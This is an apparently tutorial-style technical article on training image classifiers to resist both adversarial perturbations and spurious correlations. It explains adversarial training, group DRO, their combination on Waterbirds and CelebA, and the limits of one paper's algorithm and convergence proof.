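# Training classifiers to resist both adversarial perturbations and spurious correlations

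## Adversarial examples, spurious correlations and the usual remedy for each

An image classifier is a program, usually a large neural network, that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. Classifiers that are nearly always right on ordinary test pictures can still fail in two well-documented ways. An adversarial example is a picture that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the classifier returns the wrong label. A spurious correlation is a pattern in the training data that accompanies a label but doesn't determine it, and a classifier that relies on one fails where the pattern doesn't hold. The standard remedy for adversarial examples is adversarial training, and a common remedy for spurious correlations is group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO). Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial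 and Natural Distributional Robustness*, observed that researchers mostly study the two problems separately. Fewer researchers try to handle both in one training run.

A classifier that sorts bird photographs into waterbirds and landbirds can fail because of either a spurious correlation or an adversarial perturbation. If almost every forest in its training set had a landbird in front of it, the classifier may label an unaltered photograph of a gull against bamboo "landbird" because it gives more weight to the trees than to the bird. Even if it labels the gull correctly, someone who knows the network's parameters can change the pixel values by amounts too small to see and make it output "landbird".

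Ordinary training goes by the name empirical risk minimisation (ERM). A loss function L scores each prediction, with high values for confident mistakes, and training adjusts the network's parameters θ to make the average loss over the training examples as small as possible:

min over θ of the average of L(θ; x, y)

Here x is an image and y is its label. ERM assumes that test images come from the same distribution as training images. An attacker who perturbs test images violates this assumption, as does a change in how often gulls appear in forests.

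### Adversarial perturbations and adversarial training

An adversarial perturbation is a change δ to an image, within a size limit, that makes the model misclassify it. The size limit is called the budget, ε, and the size of δ is measured by a norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the summed squares of all the changes, so a large change in one place leaves less room for changes elsewhere. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) set up a public leaderboard of defences with fixed budgets of 8/255 in ℓ∞ or 0.5 in ℓ2 for the small photographs of the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 datasets, and 4/255 in ℓ∞ for the larger photographs of ImageNet. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets every pixel value move by up to eight steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Such limits are meant to keep the image's true label the same.

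Adversarial training puts the attacker inside the training loop. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a min-max problem:

min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ; x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximisation searches for the perturbation that most increases the current model's loss, and the outer minimisation trains the model on the resulting images. If the inner maximum is small for an image, no perturbation within the budget can produce a high loss on it, which is a stronger property than resistance to one particular attack.

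Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so practitioners approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). The procedure starts from a random point within the budget. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which gives for every pixel the direction of change that raises the loss, and moves each pixel a small step that way. If the total change now exceeds the budget, a projection brings it back to the nearest allowed point; for ℓ∞ this just means clipping each pixel's change to the range from −ε to ε. After several rounds of this, the model takes an ordinary training step on the perturbed image. (An older attack, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single large step and stops.)

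PGD finds only a local maximum of the loss, so it could miss much worse perturbations. Mądry and colleagues tested this by restarting it from 100,000 random points around individual test images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. That supports treating PGD as about as strong as any attack that uses only gradients, though the restarts could have missed a rare, isolated perturbation. Their best CIFAR-10 network kept 46% accuracy against the strongest attacks they tried.

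Defences have improved considerably since. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveys 186 adversarially trained models from the RobustBench leaderboard. The most robust of them on CIFAR-10 reaches 75.28% accuracy under attack at a perturbation budget of 8/255, and 93.6% on unaltered images. However, the surveyed models are less accurate on unaltered images than ordinarily trained networks of the same or a similar architecture, by an average of 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points depending on the dataset and norm. About half of the comparisons use a similar architecture rather than the same one, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

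Croce and colleagues explain that any accuracy measured under attack is an upper bound on the model's robust accuracy, because an attack can fail even when a successful perturbation exists. A badly tuned attack therefore makes a model look more robust than it is.

### Spurious features, groups and group DRO

The adversarial training objective has no term for the background of an image, such as the bamboo forest behind the gull. Handling backgrounds requires distinguishing core features, which determine the label, from spurious features, which go with the label in the training data but do not determine it. For the gull, the shape of the bird is core and the forest is spurious. In the formal version that Moayeri and colleagues use, the label depends on the input only through the core features, so once those are known, the spurious features give no further information about the label.

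Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, turned this distinction into a training method. They divide the training data into groups, one for each combination of label and spurious attribute. Two kinds of bird and two kinds of background make four groups, and the gull belongs to "waterbird on land". Group DRO then minimises the loss of whichever group is worst off:

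min over θ of [ max over groups g of the average of L(θ; x, y) within g ]

Group DRO is a special case of distributionally robust optimization, in which the designer specifies a set of possible test distributions, called the ambiguity set, and trains against the worst one. In group DRO, the set contains every possible mixture of the groups. Loss is highest when the mixture puts all its weight on the worst group, so the formula needs only a maximum over groups.

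Switching to the worst group at every step makes training unstable, so Sagawa and colleagues keep a weight for each group and adjust it gradually. At each step, the algorithm picks a group, draws examples from it and measures their loss. It multiplies the group's weight by the exponential of that loss times a small step size, rescales all the weights to sum to one, and updates the network in proportion to the group's weight. With a step size of 0.01, a hundred updates at a loss of 2 multiply a group's weight by about 7.4 before rescaling, while a hundred updates at a loss of 0.1 multiply it by 1.1. If the model keeps misclassifying waterbirds on land, that group comes to dominate training. As the model learns to classify them, their losses fall and the other groups' weights catch up.

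The method needs a group label for every training image, though not at test time. It can still work when those labels are somewhat wrong. In one experiment on celebrity faces, Sagawa and colleagues replaced the spurious attribute, gender, with "wearing lipstick" in the group labels and added four irrelevant attributes, making 64 groups. Accuracy on the worst of the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the correct groups and 37.8% with ERM.

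### Why group DRO needs regularisation

Group DRO barely improves on ordinary training when applied naively to a large network. Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet50, a standard image network, on bird photographs and on celebrity faces. Ordinary training to convergence gave at least 99.9% training accuracy even on the worst group, and high average test accuracy, but worst-group test accuracy was only 60.0% for birds and 41.1% for faces. Group DRO gave similar results. Once a network fits every training example, every group's training loss is close to zero, so changing the groups' weights has little effect. The network has memorised the few waterbirds on land in its training set without learning what would let it recognise new ones.

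The remedy is regularisation strong enough to stop the network from fitting every training example. This can be an ℓ2 penalty on the size of the parameters (the same norm is also used to measure perturbations) or early stopping. Sagawa and colleagues raised the penalty from the usual 0.0001 to 1.0 for birds and 0.1 for faces. For early stopping, they ended training after one pass through the data. They also searched over penalties and stopping points for the best setting of each method.

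| Worst-group test accuracy (%) | Birds, ERM | Birds, group DRO | Faces, ERM | Faces, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong ℓ2 penalty | 21.3 | 84.6 | 37.8 | 86.7 |
| Early stopping | 6.7 | 86.0 | 25.0 | 88.3 |
| Best setting found | 63.7 | 91.4 | 47.8 | 88.9 |

Regularisation alone lowers ERM's accuracy on the worst group. Under ERM, a network that cannot fit every example makes its errors on the rare group, because those errors raise the average loss least. With group DRO, average accuracy fell instead, by 3.5 points on birds and 2.0 on faces at the best settings. The ERM columns also show how much the "ordinary training" baseline varies with the settings, which affects any claimed improvement over it.

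Part of the gain in the last row comes from adding C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the size of the group and C is a constant to tune. Sagawa and colleagues add this term because models generalise worse on small groups than on large ones. With the strong penalty on birds, it raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%. Sampling every group equally often, a much simpler form of reweighting, achieved most of the gain too, with worst-group accuracy of 88.0% on birds and 83.3% on faces.

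Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, proved a version of the memorisation argument. In a linear model with more parameters than training examples, every gradient step is a combination of the training inputs, however the examples are weighted. Training can therefore reach only a limited set of parameter values, and exactly one of them fits all the examples. ERM and group DRO must both end at that solution if they drive the training error to zero. The paper extended the result to very wide neural networks and showed that regularisation helps only if it lowers training performance substantially. The theorem assumes that training continues indefinitely, so it does not rule out that early stopping could help.

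*On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) found that an ERM network encodes the core features about as well as a group DRO network does, and that group DRO, when it works, mainly improves how the final linear layer weights them. The ERM network has learned the shape of the gull, but its output depends too much on the trees.

Regularisation is still needed. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), group DRO often made only negligible updates to a trained classifier, probably because the losses were already minimal. *STaR-DRO* (2026), a newer group-reweighting method, treats weight decay, which is closely related to the ℓ2 penalty, as part of the robustness mechanism.

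### Waterbirds and CelebA

The birds and faces come from two datasets that most of this literature shares. Sagawa and colleagues built Waterbirds by cutting birds out of one photo collection and pasting them onto land or water backgrounds from another. In training, 95% of each kind of bird appears on its matching background. CelebA consists of real photographs of celebrities. The label is hair colour, blond or not, and the spurious attribute is gender. Chiu and Ma (2022), in *Learning Representations Robust to Group Shifts and Adversarial Examples*, give the group sizes:

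| Dataset | Group | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | landbird on land | 3,498 | 467 | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds | landbird on water | 184 | 466 | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds | waterbird on land | 56 | 133 | 642 |
| Waterbirds | waterbird on water | 1,057 | 133 | 642 |
| CelebA | non-blond woman | 71,629 | 8,535 | 9,767 |
| CelebA | non-blond man | 66,874 | 8,276 | 7,535 |
| CelebA | blond woman | 22,880 | 2,874 | 2,480 |
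| CelebA | blond man | 1,387 | 182 | 180 |

The Waterbirds test set is deliberately balanced so that each kind of bird appears equally often on land and on water. Average accuracy on it depends on how the groups are weighted. A classifier that used only the background would score 50% on the unweighted test images. Sagawa and colleagues instead weight each group's accuracy by its share of the training set, and by that measure the same classifier would score 95%, even though it would misclassify every waterbird on land.

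Waterbirds also contains labelling errors. *MaskTune* (2022) reported that some landbird species are labelled "waterbird". *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (Jo, Kim and Chae, 2025) reported three such species. In its experiments, group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 90.6% with the original labels and 94.1% with corrected ones. Many published improvements on this dataset are smaller than that 3.5-point difference.

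CelebA's test set has only 180 blond men, which makes accuracy on that group imprecise. One photograph changes it by more than half a percentage point, and Sagawa and colleagues report 88.9% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. Gender is also not the only spurious feature. *DDB* (2025) points out that most of the blond people in the dataset are women with long hair. The usual four groups are not divided by hair length.

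Waterbirds and CelebA are both still in use. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) lists group DRO's worst-group accuracy as 90.6% on Waterbirds and 89.3% on CelebA. Jo and colleagues give the same figures with the same error bars, so both papers' numbers almost certainly come from a single set of runs and should not be counted as independent results.

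### Four accuracies and one question

On unaltered images, average accuracy is accuracy over the whole test set, and worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy of any group. Average accuracy under attack and worst-group accuracy under attack are the same two quantities measured on perturbed images. Croce and colleagues use "robust accuracy" to mean accuracy under attack, while Chiu and Ma use it to mean worst-group accuracy.

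The four numbers constrain one another. Worst-group accuracy cannot exceed the average over groups, however the groups are weighted. Accuracy under a properly run attack cannot exceed accuracy without one, because the perturbation budget always allows the attacker to leave an image unchanged.

Chiu and Ma asked whether a single model could have both kinds of robustness, and trained one to minimize the worst group's loss on perturbed inputs. Because this objective combines adversarial training with group DRO, the model should beat ordinary training (ERM) both under attack and on the worst group. It is harder to match or beat adversarial training under attack and group DRO on the worst group, and the model may not do so, because adversarial training can make a classifier rely more on backgrounds, as Moayeri and colleagues found.

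## Writing one objective for both kinds of robustness

The objective that Chiu and Ma used changes ordinary training in two ways at once: it puts the attacker of adversarial training inside the average, and it takes that average over the worst-off group, as group DRO does. With each change either made or left out, a fixed model θ has four losses, which correspond to the four accuracies:

| | Unaltered images | Perturbed images |
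|---|---|---|
| Whole training set | average of L(θ; x, y) | average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ; x + δ, y) ] |
| Worst group | max over g of the average within g of L(θ; x, y) | max over g of the average within g of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ; x + δ, y) ] |

The joint objective minimises the loss in the bottom right corner:

min over θ of [ max over groups g of the average within g of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ; x + δ, y) ] ]

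The maximum over δ is inside the average, so the attacker can choose a different perturbation for every image. If it were outside, the attacker would have to use a single perturbation for a whole group, which is a much weaker attack. The maximum over g is outside the average, so it selects the group with the highest average loss after the attack. This may not be the worst group on unaltered images. For example, a model may classify every landbird on water correctly, but by such thin margins that small perturbations cause misclassifications.

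Chiu and Ma started from the general form of distributionally robust optimisation, replaced the ordinary loss with the loss on the worst perturbation, and restricted the ambiguity set to mixtures of groups. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) arrived at the same formula in *Towards Fairness-Aware Adversarial Learning*, using classes as the groups.

### Why the worst group is also the worst mixture

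Let a_g be the average loss under attack in group g. A test distribution that mixes the groups with weights q_g, none negative and all summing to one, gives the model a loss of

q_1 a_1 + q_2 a_2 + … + q_m a_m

This expression is linear in the weights, so the worst mixture puts all its weight on the worst group, just as in group DRO without an attacker. Chiu and Ma justify this step with linear programming. A linear function on the set of allowed weights reaches its maximum at a corner, and each corner puts all the weight on a single group. If two groups tie for worst, any mixture of the two gives the same maximum.

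The weights leave the attacker's problem unchanged. Multiplying an image's loss by a positive number doesn't move the perturbation at which that loss peaks.

### Two bounds and their limits

A model's joint loss is at least as large as both its worst-group loss on unaltered images and its average loss under attack.

**J ≥ W.** Because δ = 0 is always allowed, the maximum loss over δ is at least the loss on the unaltered image. Averaging within a group preserves this inequality, and so does taking the maximum over groups.

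J ≥ A because the training set is one mixture of the groups, weighted by their shares of the data. A is the loss under attack on that mixture, and J is the loss under attack on the worst mixture.

A low joint loss therefore guarantees that W and A are both low. It also limits the error rate, which matters more than the loss in practice. If a classifier trained with the usual cross-entropy loss mislabels an image, it gave the true label a probability of at most one half, so the loss on that image is at least ln 2, or about 0.693. A joint loss of 0.1 thus means that at most 0.1/0.693, or 14.4%, of any group is misclassified under attack.

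Average loss under attack gives a much weaker guarantee about groups. If the average is A, a group that makes up a share s of the data can have a loss as high as A/s, because it contributes only s times its own loss to the average. In the Waterbirds dataset, 56 of the 4,795 training images show waterbirds on land. With an average loss under attack of 0.01, that group's loss could be as high as 0.86, which is enough for the model to misclassify every image in it.

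However, the model that minimises J can at best tie with a successfully trained specialist on the specialist's own training loss. Adversarial training minimises A directly, so if it succeeds, no other model of the same architecture has a lower A. The same holds for group DRO and W. The bounds don't determine how much higher A and W may be for the joint minimiser.

They also concern exact maxima on the training data. PGD may miss the worst perturbation. The joint loss measured in training is then lower than J, and the guarantee covers only attacks no stronger than the one used in training. A network that has memorised the 56 training images of waterbirds on land can also have a low joint loss in training and still fail on new images. Any advantage of joint training over the specialists on test images would have to come from how the networks generalise, so only experiments can show whether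 there is one.

### An example with two models

The group shares in Waterbirds are roughly 0.73, 0.04, 0.01 and 0.22. Suppose two models have the following error rates under attack. The rates are invented, and the loss is the error rate.

| Group | Share of training data | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 0.73 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Landbird on water | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Waterbird on land | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
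| Waterbird on water | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| Average, weighted by share | | 0.227 | 0.307 |
| Worst group | | 0.60 | 0.40 |

Model A's average error under attack is 0.73 × 0.20 + 0.04 × 0.50 + 0.01 × 0.60 + 0.22 × 0.25 = 0.227. Plain adversarial training would select A because this average is eight percentage points lower than B's. The joint objective would select B because its worst-group error is 20 points lower than A's.

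The shares explain the disagreement. In the weighted average, cutting the error rate for landbirds on land by one percentage point counts as much as cutting the rate for waterbirds on land by 73 points. Model A makes more than twice as many mistakes on landbirds on water as on landbirds on land, as one would expect from a model that relies on backgrounds, but those mistakes add very little to its weighted average error.

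Which model is better depends on where it will be used. If birds and backgrounds are paired as they are in the training set, A is better. On the balanced Waterbirds test set, the unweighted error rate under attack would be 0.367 for A and 0.333 for B. So B can be better even when only some of the images show waterbirds on land.

One weakness of the joint objective is that improvements outside the worst group don't lower the joint loss. Suppose a third model, C, has an error rate of 0.40 in every group. C is worse than B in three groups and equal in the fourth, yet both have a joint loss of 0.40. For a related reason, Zhang and colleagues consider the set of all mixtures too pessimistic and limit how far the class weights can move from equality. As a simple illustration, suppose no mixture could contain more than 10% waterbirds on land. The worst remaining mixture would give B an error rate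 of 0.355 (10% at 0.40 and 90% at 0.35) and C a rate of 0.40, so B would rank ahead of C.

### Why not add the two losses?

A simpler way to combine the two aims is to minimise a weighted sum of the specialist losses:

λA + (1 − λ)W, with λ between 0 and 1

The joint loss J is at least as large as both A and W, so it is at least as large as this sum. A low J therefore guarantees a low sum, but the sum can be low when J is high. For example, a model might misclassify 5% of every group on unaltered images and, under attack, every waterbird on land and 10% of each of the other three groups. With the shares above, its average error under attack is only 0.109, because waterbirds on land contribute just 0.01. Its worst-group error on unaltered images is 0.05. With λ = 0.5, the sum is about 0.08, while J is 1.00.

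The sum misses this failure because neither of its terms measures a rare group under attack. A covers attacks when the groups appear in their usual proportions, and W covers unusual proportions without an attack. If a designer expects the two problems to occur only separately, the sum may be the better choice, since λ sets the weight on each and the model gives up nothing to guard against the combination. The joint objective has no parameter for weighting the two problems. The closest is its budget ε, since the objective reduces to group DRO at ε = 0.

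### The objective as a set of test distributions

The mixtures in group DRO's ambiguity set change only how often each kind of image appears, while the distributions in adversarial training's ambiguity set contain new images. Describing the adversarial set requires a measure of how far one distribution is from another.

The Wasserstein distance supplies one. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, explain it with piles of sand. Treat each distribution as a pile, with more sand where images are more probable. A transport plan is a set of instructions for reshaping one pile into the other: how much sand to take from each place and where to put it. For images, the distance between two places is the size of the perturbation that turns one picture into the other, measured in a norm such as ℓ2 or ℓ∞. The Wasserstein distance of order p is then

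W_p = the smallest value, over all transport plans, of ( average of distance^p )^(1/p)

At order 1, this is the smallest average distance that the sand can travel. Higher orders give more weight to the grains that travel furthest. Suppose the optimal plan for a dataset of 100 images leaves 99 in place and moves one by 10 units. The distance between the old and the new dataset is then 0.1 at order 1, 1 at order 2 and 6.3 at order 10. As the order tends to infinity, the distance approaches 10. In that limit, only the longest trip counts, regardless of how much sand makes it.

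An infinite-order Wasserstein ball of radius ε around the training data therefore contains exactly the distributions that one can reach without moving any grain further than ε. That is the same rule that binds the attacker in adversarial training. Staib and Jegelka (2017), in *Distributionally Robust Deep Learning as a Generalization of Adversarial Training*, proved that the worst expected loss over this ball equals the average loss under attack. The proof has two halves:

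1. Move every training image to the point within ε where its loss is highest. No image has moved further than ε, so the resulting distribution belongs to the ball, and its expected loss is the average loss under attack. The worst distribution in the ball is at least this bad.
2. Take any distribution in the ball. Some plan produces it by moving each grain at most ε, so no grain ends up with a higher loss than the worst point within reach of its starting place. A plan may split one image's sand between several destinations, but splitting can't beat sending all of it to the worst one. The expected loss is therefore at most the average loss under attack.

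Kuhn and colleagues' version of the theorem requires a closed and bounded input space and a loss that does not drop suddenly at its peaks. Pixel values in a fixed range and an ordinary neural network meet these conditions. The attacker must also be unable to change labels, which Jo and colleagues ensure by making the distance between examples with different labels infinite. The equivalence is now a standard way to describe adversarial training, and *Wasserstein distributional adversarial training for deep neural networks* (2025) and *A stochastic smoothing framework for nonconvex-nonconcave minEmax problems* (2025) both use it.

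The joint objective combines the two sets. Its ambiguity set contains every distribution of the form

q_1 Q_1 + q_2 Q_2 + … + q_m Q_m

where the weights q_g are free and each Q_g lies within an infinite-order Wasserstein distance ε of the training distribution of group g. Jo and colleagues use a set of this form, with a separate radius for each group and with distances between learned features instead of pixels. To find the worst member, fix the weights first. The groups then separate, because the choice of Q_1 has no effect on the loss under Q_2. The worst Q_g gives the average loss under attack in group g, by Staib and Jegelka's theorem, and the worst weights put everything on the worst group. This is the joint objective again.

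| Ambiguity set | Group proportions | Images | Training method |
|---|---|---|---|
| The training distribution alone | fixed | fixed | ERM |
| All mixtures of the groups | free | fixed | Group DRO |
| An infinite-order ball around the training distribution | fixed | each may move by up to ε | Adversarial training |
| All mixtures of groups, each within such a ball | free | each may move by up to ε | Joint objective |

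A single Wasserstein ball around the whole training set would not cover both kinds of shift. To turn a dataset with 1% waterbirds on land into one with only waterbirds on land, a transport plan would have to change the labels of most images, which no finite radius permits. Jo and colleagues note that their set can contain distributions far from the training data by the usual measures. Its free weights allow large changes in proportions, while its balls allow small changes to pixels.

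The joint objective doesn't cover images outside this set. The set contains no gull in a desert if the training data has no deserts. With a budget of 8/255 in ℓ∞, it doesn't contain a new photograph of a gull in a forest either, because any two photographs differ by more than that at some pixel. A model can therefore be robust to small perturbations of the 56 training images and still fail to recognise a new bird.

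### Sharing the budget between images

At finite orders, the attacker in a Wasserstein ball is stronger. Staib and Jegelka show that, up to a small error, the constraint only requires the average of distance^p over the whole training set to be at most ε^p. The attacker can therefore leave some images alone and make larger changes to images that are easier to push across the decision boundary. In *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*, Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023) also contrast attacks that have the same limit on every image with attacks that perturb images unevenly.

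The worst loss over a finite-order ball is at least the average loss under attack for the same ε, so training against the larger set should also protect against ordinary attacks if it reaches a low loss. Staib and Jegelka tested this on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, with a budget of 0.1 and orders 2, 3, 4 and 7. As the order rose, the amounts by which individual images moved clustered around 0.1, as the theory predicts. But against a multi-step attack, ordinary adversarial training with several steps gave the lowest test error, ahead of their own method at order 2. They suggest that their algorithm may not have found the worst distribution, or that training to resist the stronger attack may have raised the model's loss on ordinary ones. Jo and colleagues chose infinite order for computational convenience, since each image then has its own limit and can be attacked separately.

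### Sets that only reweight the training images

Many ambiguity sets use a divergence instead of a transport distance. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, for example, compares the probabilities that two distributions give to the same image, and it is infinite if the test distribution gives any probability to an image that has zero probability under the training distribution. Because the training data is a finite list of images, a divergence ball around it contains only reweightings of those images, as Jo and colleagues point out. The ball leaves out a perturbed gull, however small the perturbation, because that image isn't on the list. *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity* (2020) accordingly finds close links between adversarial training and Wasserstein sets, but no strong theoretical connection for divergence sets.

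Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is a well-known reweighting objective. *Just Train Twice* (2021) describes its ambiguity set as all subpopulations that make up a fraction α of the training distribution. The worst of these is the fraction α of images with the highest losses, so the objective is the average loss over those images. With α set to the share of waterbirds on land, CVaR on Waterbirds would average the 56 highest losses, whichever groups they came from. No group of 56 or more images can have a higher average loss, so CVaR is an upper bound on the worst-group loss that requires no group labels.

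The CVaR objective is more pessimistic than group DRO. The 56 hardest images need not share a background or anything else, and on Waterbirds they could easily include some of the mislabelled landbirds. Chiu and Ma say they use predefined groups because earlier work shows that divergence balls can make models overly pessimistic. One could put an attacker inside CVaR, as they do with group DRO, and the same proofs would establish both bounds, but the model would then train on perturbed versions of any mislabelled images among the hardest.

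## Training on the joint objective, step by step

Minimising the joint objective exactly would mean finding the worst perturbation of every training image, and then the worst group, before each change to the network. Chiu and Ma's algorithm, adversarial group DRO, works with running estimates instead. Each training step attacks one batch of images, adjusts one group's weight and changes the network slightly. (The paper also appeared under the title *Robust Representation Learning for Group Shifts and Adversarial Examples*.)

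### The seven operations in a training step

The pseudocode in Chiu and Ma's paper repeats these operations:

1. Pick one of the m groups at random, with equal probabilities, and draw a batch of images from it.
2. Give every image a starting perturbation δ of Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to δ and keep only its signs. Change each pixel value by η_δ × q_g in the direction of its sign, where η_δ is a step size and q_g is the group's current weight.
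4. Project δ back to the budget ε. Repeat operations 3 and 4 until K attack steps are complete.
5. Multiply q_g by exp(η_q × loss), using the loss on the perturbed batch.
6. Divide all the group weights by their sum, so that they add up to one again.
7. Move the parameters θ by η_θ × q_g times the gradient of the same loss, in the direction that lowers it.

Operations 2 to 4 are PGD, except for the factor q_g. The other operations are group DRO, with the loss computed on perturbed images instead of the original ones.

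Operation 1 already rebalances the training set, because it draws waterbirds on land as often as landbirds on land. If the weights start equal (the pseudocode gives no starting values), the algorithm begins as adversarial training with equal sampling of the groups, and the weights then shift the emphasis further.

Chiu and Ma used these settings:

| Setting | Waterbirds and CelebA | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
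| Network | ResNet-50, pretrained | ResNet-110, trained from scratch |
| Batch size | 110 | 128 |
| Learning rate η_θ | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| ℓ∞ budget ε | 2/255 | 2/255 and 8/255 |
| Attack steps K | 5 | 5 |
| Attack step size η_δ | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Weight rate η_q | 0.01 | 0.01 |

A pretrained network starts from parameters already fitted to another image collection. CIFAR-10 has no labelled spurious attribute, so Chiu and Ma treated each of its ten classes as a group. They took standard hyperparameter values from earlier work without much tuning, and they expect that tuning would improve the results.

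The attack is fairly coarse. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a budget ε of 2/255 is about 0.0078. The starting noise has σ = ε², or about 0.00006, which is less than 1% of the budget, so the attack starts almost exactly at the unaltered image. The step size of 0.01 is larger than the budget. Without the factor q_g, the first step would push almost every pixel to its limit, and the other four steps could only change pixels whose gradient had switched sign.

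### The group weight inside the attack

Chiu and Ma tested two variants. "Batch" leaves q_g out of operation 3 and attacks every image in the same way. "Group", which the pseudocode shows, includes q_g, so groups with larger weights receive stronger perturbations.

The pseudocode multiplies by q_g after taking the sign of the gradient, which shortens the attack's steps. The joint objective doesn't require this, since its group weights don't change the attacker's problem. The factor might come from differentiating the weighted loss q_g × L, whose gradient is q_g times the gradient of L. But a signed attack on that loss would still take full-sized steps, because a positive factor doesn't change the signs.

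Five steps of 0.01 × q_g move a pixel by at most 0.05 × q_g, apart from the tiny starting noise. A group's perturbations can therefore reach the 2/255 limit only if its weight, q_g, is at least about 0.157.

| Group weight | Largest change to a pixel before projection | Share of a 2/255 budget | Share of an 8/255 budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0025 | 32% | 8% |
| 0.10 | 0.0050 | 64% | 16% |
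| 0.157 | 0.0078 | 100% | 25% |
| 0.25 | 0.0125 | 100% | 40% |
| 0.63 | 0.0315 | 100% | 100% |

Four groups with equal weights of 0.25 can all receive the full 2/255 attack, but none of ten classes with equal weights of 0.1 can. Because the weights sum to one, at most six classes can reach the 2/255 limit at once, and at most one can reach 8/255.

A low group weight can also reinforce itself. Suppose the model classifies landbirds on water correctly but by thin margins, and the group's weight has fallen to 0.05. The attack then uses a third of the budget and may not change any predictions. The group's measured loss stays low, and so does its weight, although a full-budget attack might have made this the worst group. Jo and colleagues deliberately give each group its own budget, but here the budgets depend on weights that change throughout training.

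This account is based on the pseudocode. The paper doesn't link to any code, and the program used in the experiments may apply the weights differently or use another pixel scale. Chiu and Ma say that most elements of δ reached the boundary in practice. That is consistent with the Batch variant, and with the Group variant on Waterbirds and CelebA if the weights mostly stayed above 0.157. It can't be true of the Group variant as written on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where at least nine of the ten classes must fall short of the boundary. Chiu and Ma still report higher worst-group accuracy under attack for the Group variant than for the Batch variant on all three datasets, so the shorter steps, if the program took them, did no obvious harm.

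### How fast the weights move

With η_q = 0.01, if a group's loss is 1.0 higher than the others', its weight grows relative to theirs by a factor of exp(0.01 × 1.0) with each of its own updates. After 100 of these updates, the total factor is e, or about 2.72. The next table shows the weights of four groups that each start at 0.25, where one group's loss stays 1.0 above the rest.

| Updates per group | Weight of the hard group | Weight of each other group | Share of a 2/255 budget for the others |
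|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 100% |
| 100 | 0.48 | 0.17 | 100% |
| 200 | 0.71 | 0.10 | 61% |
| 300 | 0.87 | 0.04 | 28% |

In real training the gap would shrink as the network learned the hard group, and the weights would move more slowly.

Each step updates one of the four groups, so 100 updates per group take about 400 steps. An epoch, meaning as many draws as there are training images, is about 44 steps on Waterbirds and 1,480 on CelebA, so the same shift in the weights takes nine epochs on Waterbirds and about a quarter of an epoch on CelebA.

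This matters because of early stopping. After one epoch on Waterbirds, each group's weight has had about 11 updates, and a steady loss gap of 1.0 would have raised the hard group's weight only from 0.25 to 0.27. A model that stops there has in effect trained on adversarial examples with the groups sampled equally. On CelebA, the same gap would have raised the weight to about 0.93 within the epoch. Chiu and Ma don't report the epoch at which each model stopped. They also allow batches that mix groups. With such batches, the weight of every group in the batch could update at each step, and the weights would move up to four times as fast.

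### What the convergence result covers

Chiu and Ma prove that the algorithm approaches the best possible joint loss at a rate of O(1/√T), where T is the number of training steps. Their bound is

expected error ≤ 2m √( 10 (B_Θ² B_∇² + B_L² log m) / T )

The error is the joint loss of the parameters averaged over all T steps, minus the lowest joint loss that any allowed parameters achieve. B_Θ is an upper limit on the size of the parameters, B_∇ on the size of the gradient, and B_L on the loss. Halving the bound takes four times as many steps.

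The guarantee is loose even where it applies. With four groups and all three limits equal to 1, the bound is about 39/√T, so guaranteeing an error of 0.1 takes roughly 153,000 steps, or 3,500 epochs of Waterbirds. *Efficient Algorithms for Empirical Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond* (2024) also criticizes group DRO methods of this type because the computation they need grows with the square of the accuracy required, which rules out highly accurate solutions. It uses variance reduction, which makes the gradient estimates less noisy, to reduce that computation.

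The bound is identical to the one that Sagawa and colleagues proved for group DRO without an attacker. If the loss at each fixed perturbation is convex in the parameters, then the maximum of these losses is too, so their proof still applies. Neither K nor ε appears in the bound because the proof assumes the inner maximum is computed exactly.

The convexity condition also excludes deep networks. A loss is convex if averaging two sets of parameters never gives a loss above the average of the two original losses. Swapping two hidden units in a deep network, along with all their connections, doesn't change the function it computes. Averaging the original and swapped parameters makes the two units identical, and the resulting network usually has a higher loss than either original. The theorem therefore applies to models such as a linear classifier with logistic loss, but not to a ResNet-50. Chiu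 and Ma describe the guarantee in their conclusion as needing only smoothness assumptions, but the proposition also requires convexity.

The proof does not cover the Group variant, even for linear models. For a linear classifier with two classes, the worst ℓ∞ perturbation moves every pixel that affects the output as far as allowed. The Batch variant finds this perturbation in one step, but the Group variant stops short of it whenever the group's weight is below 0.157.

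### Does the update lower the loss under attack?

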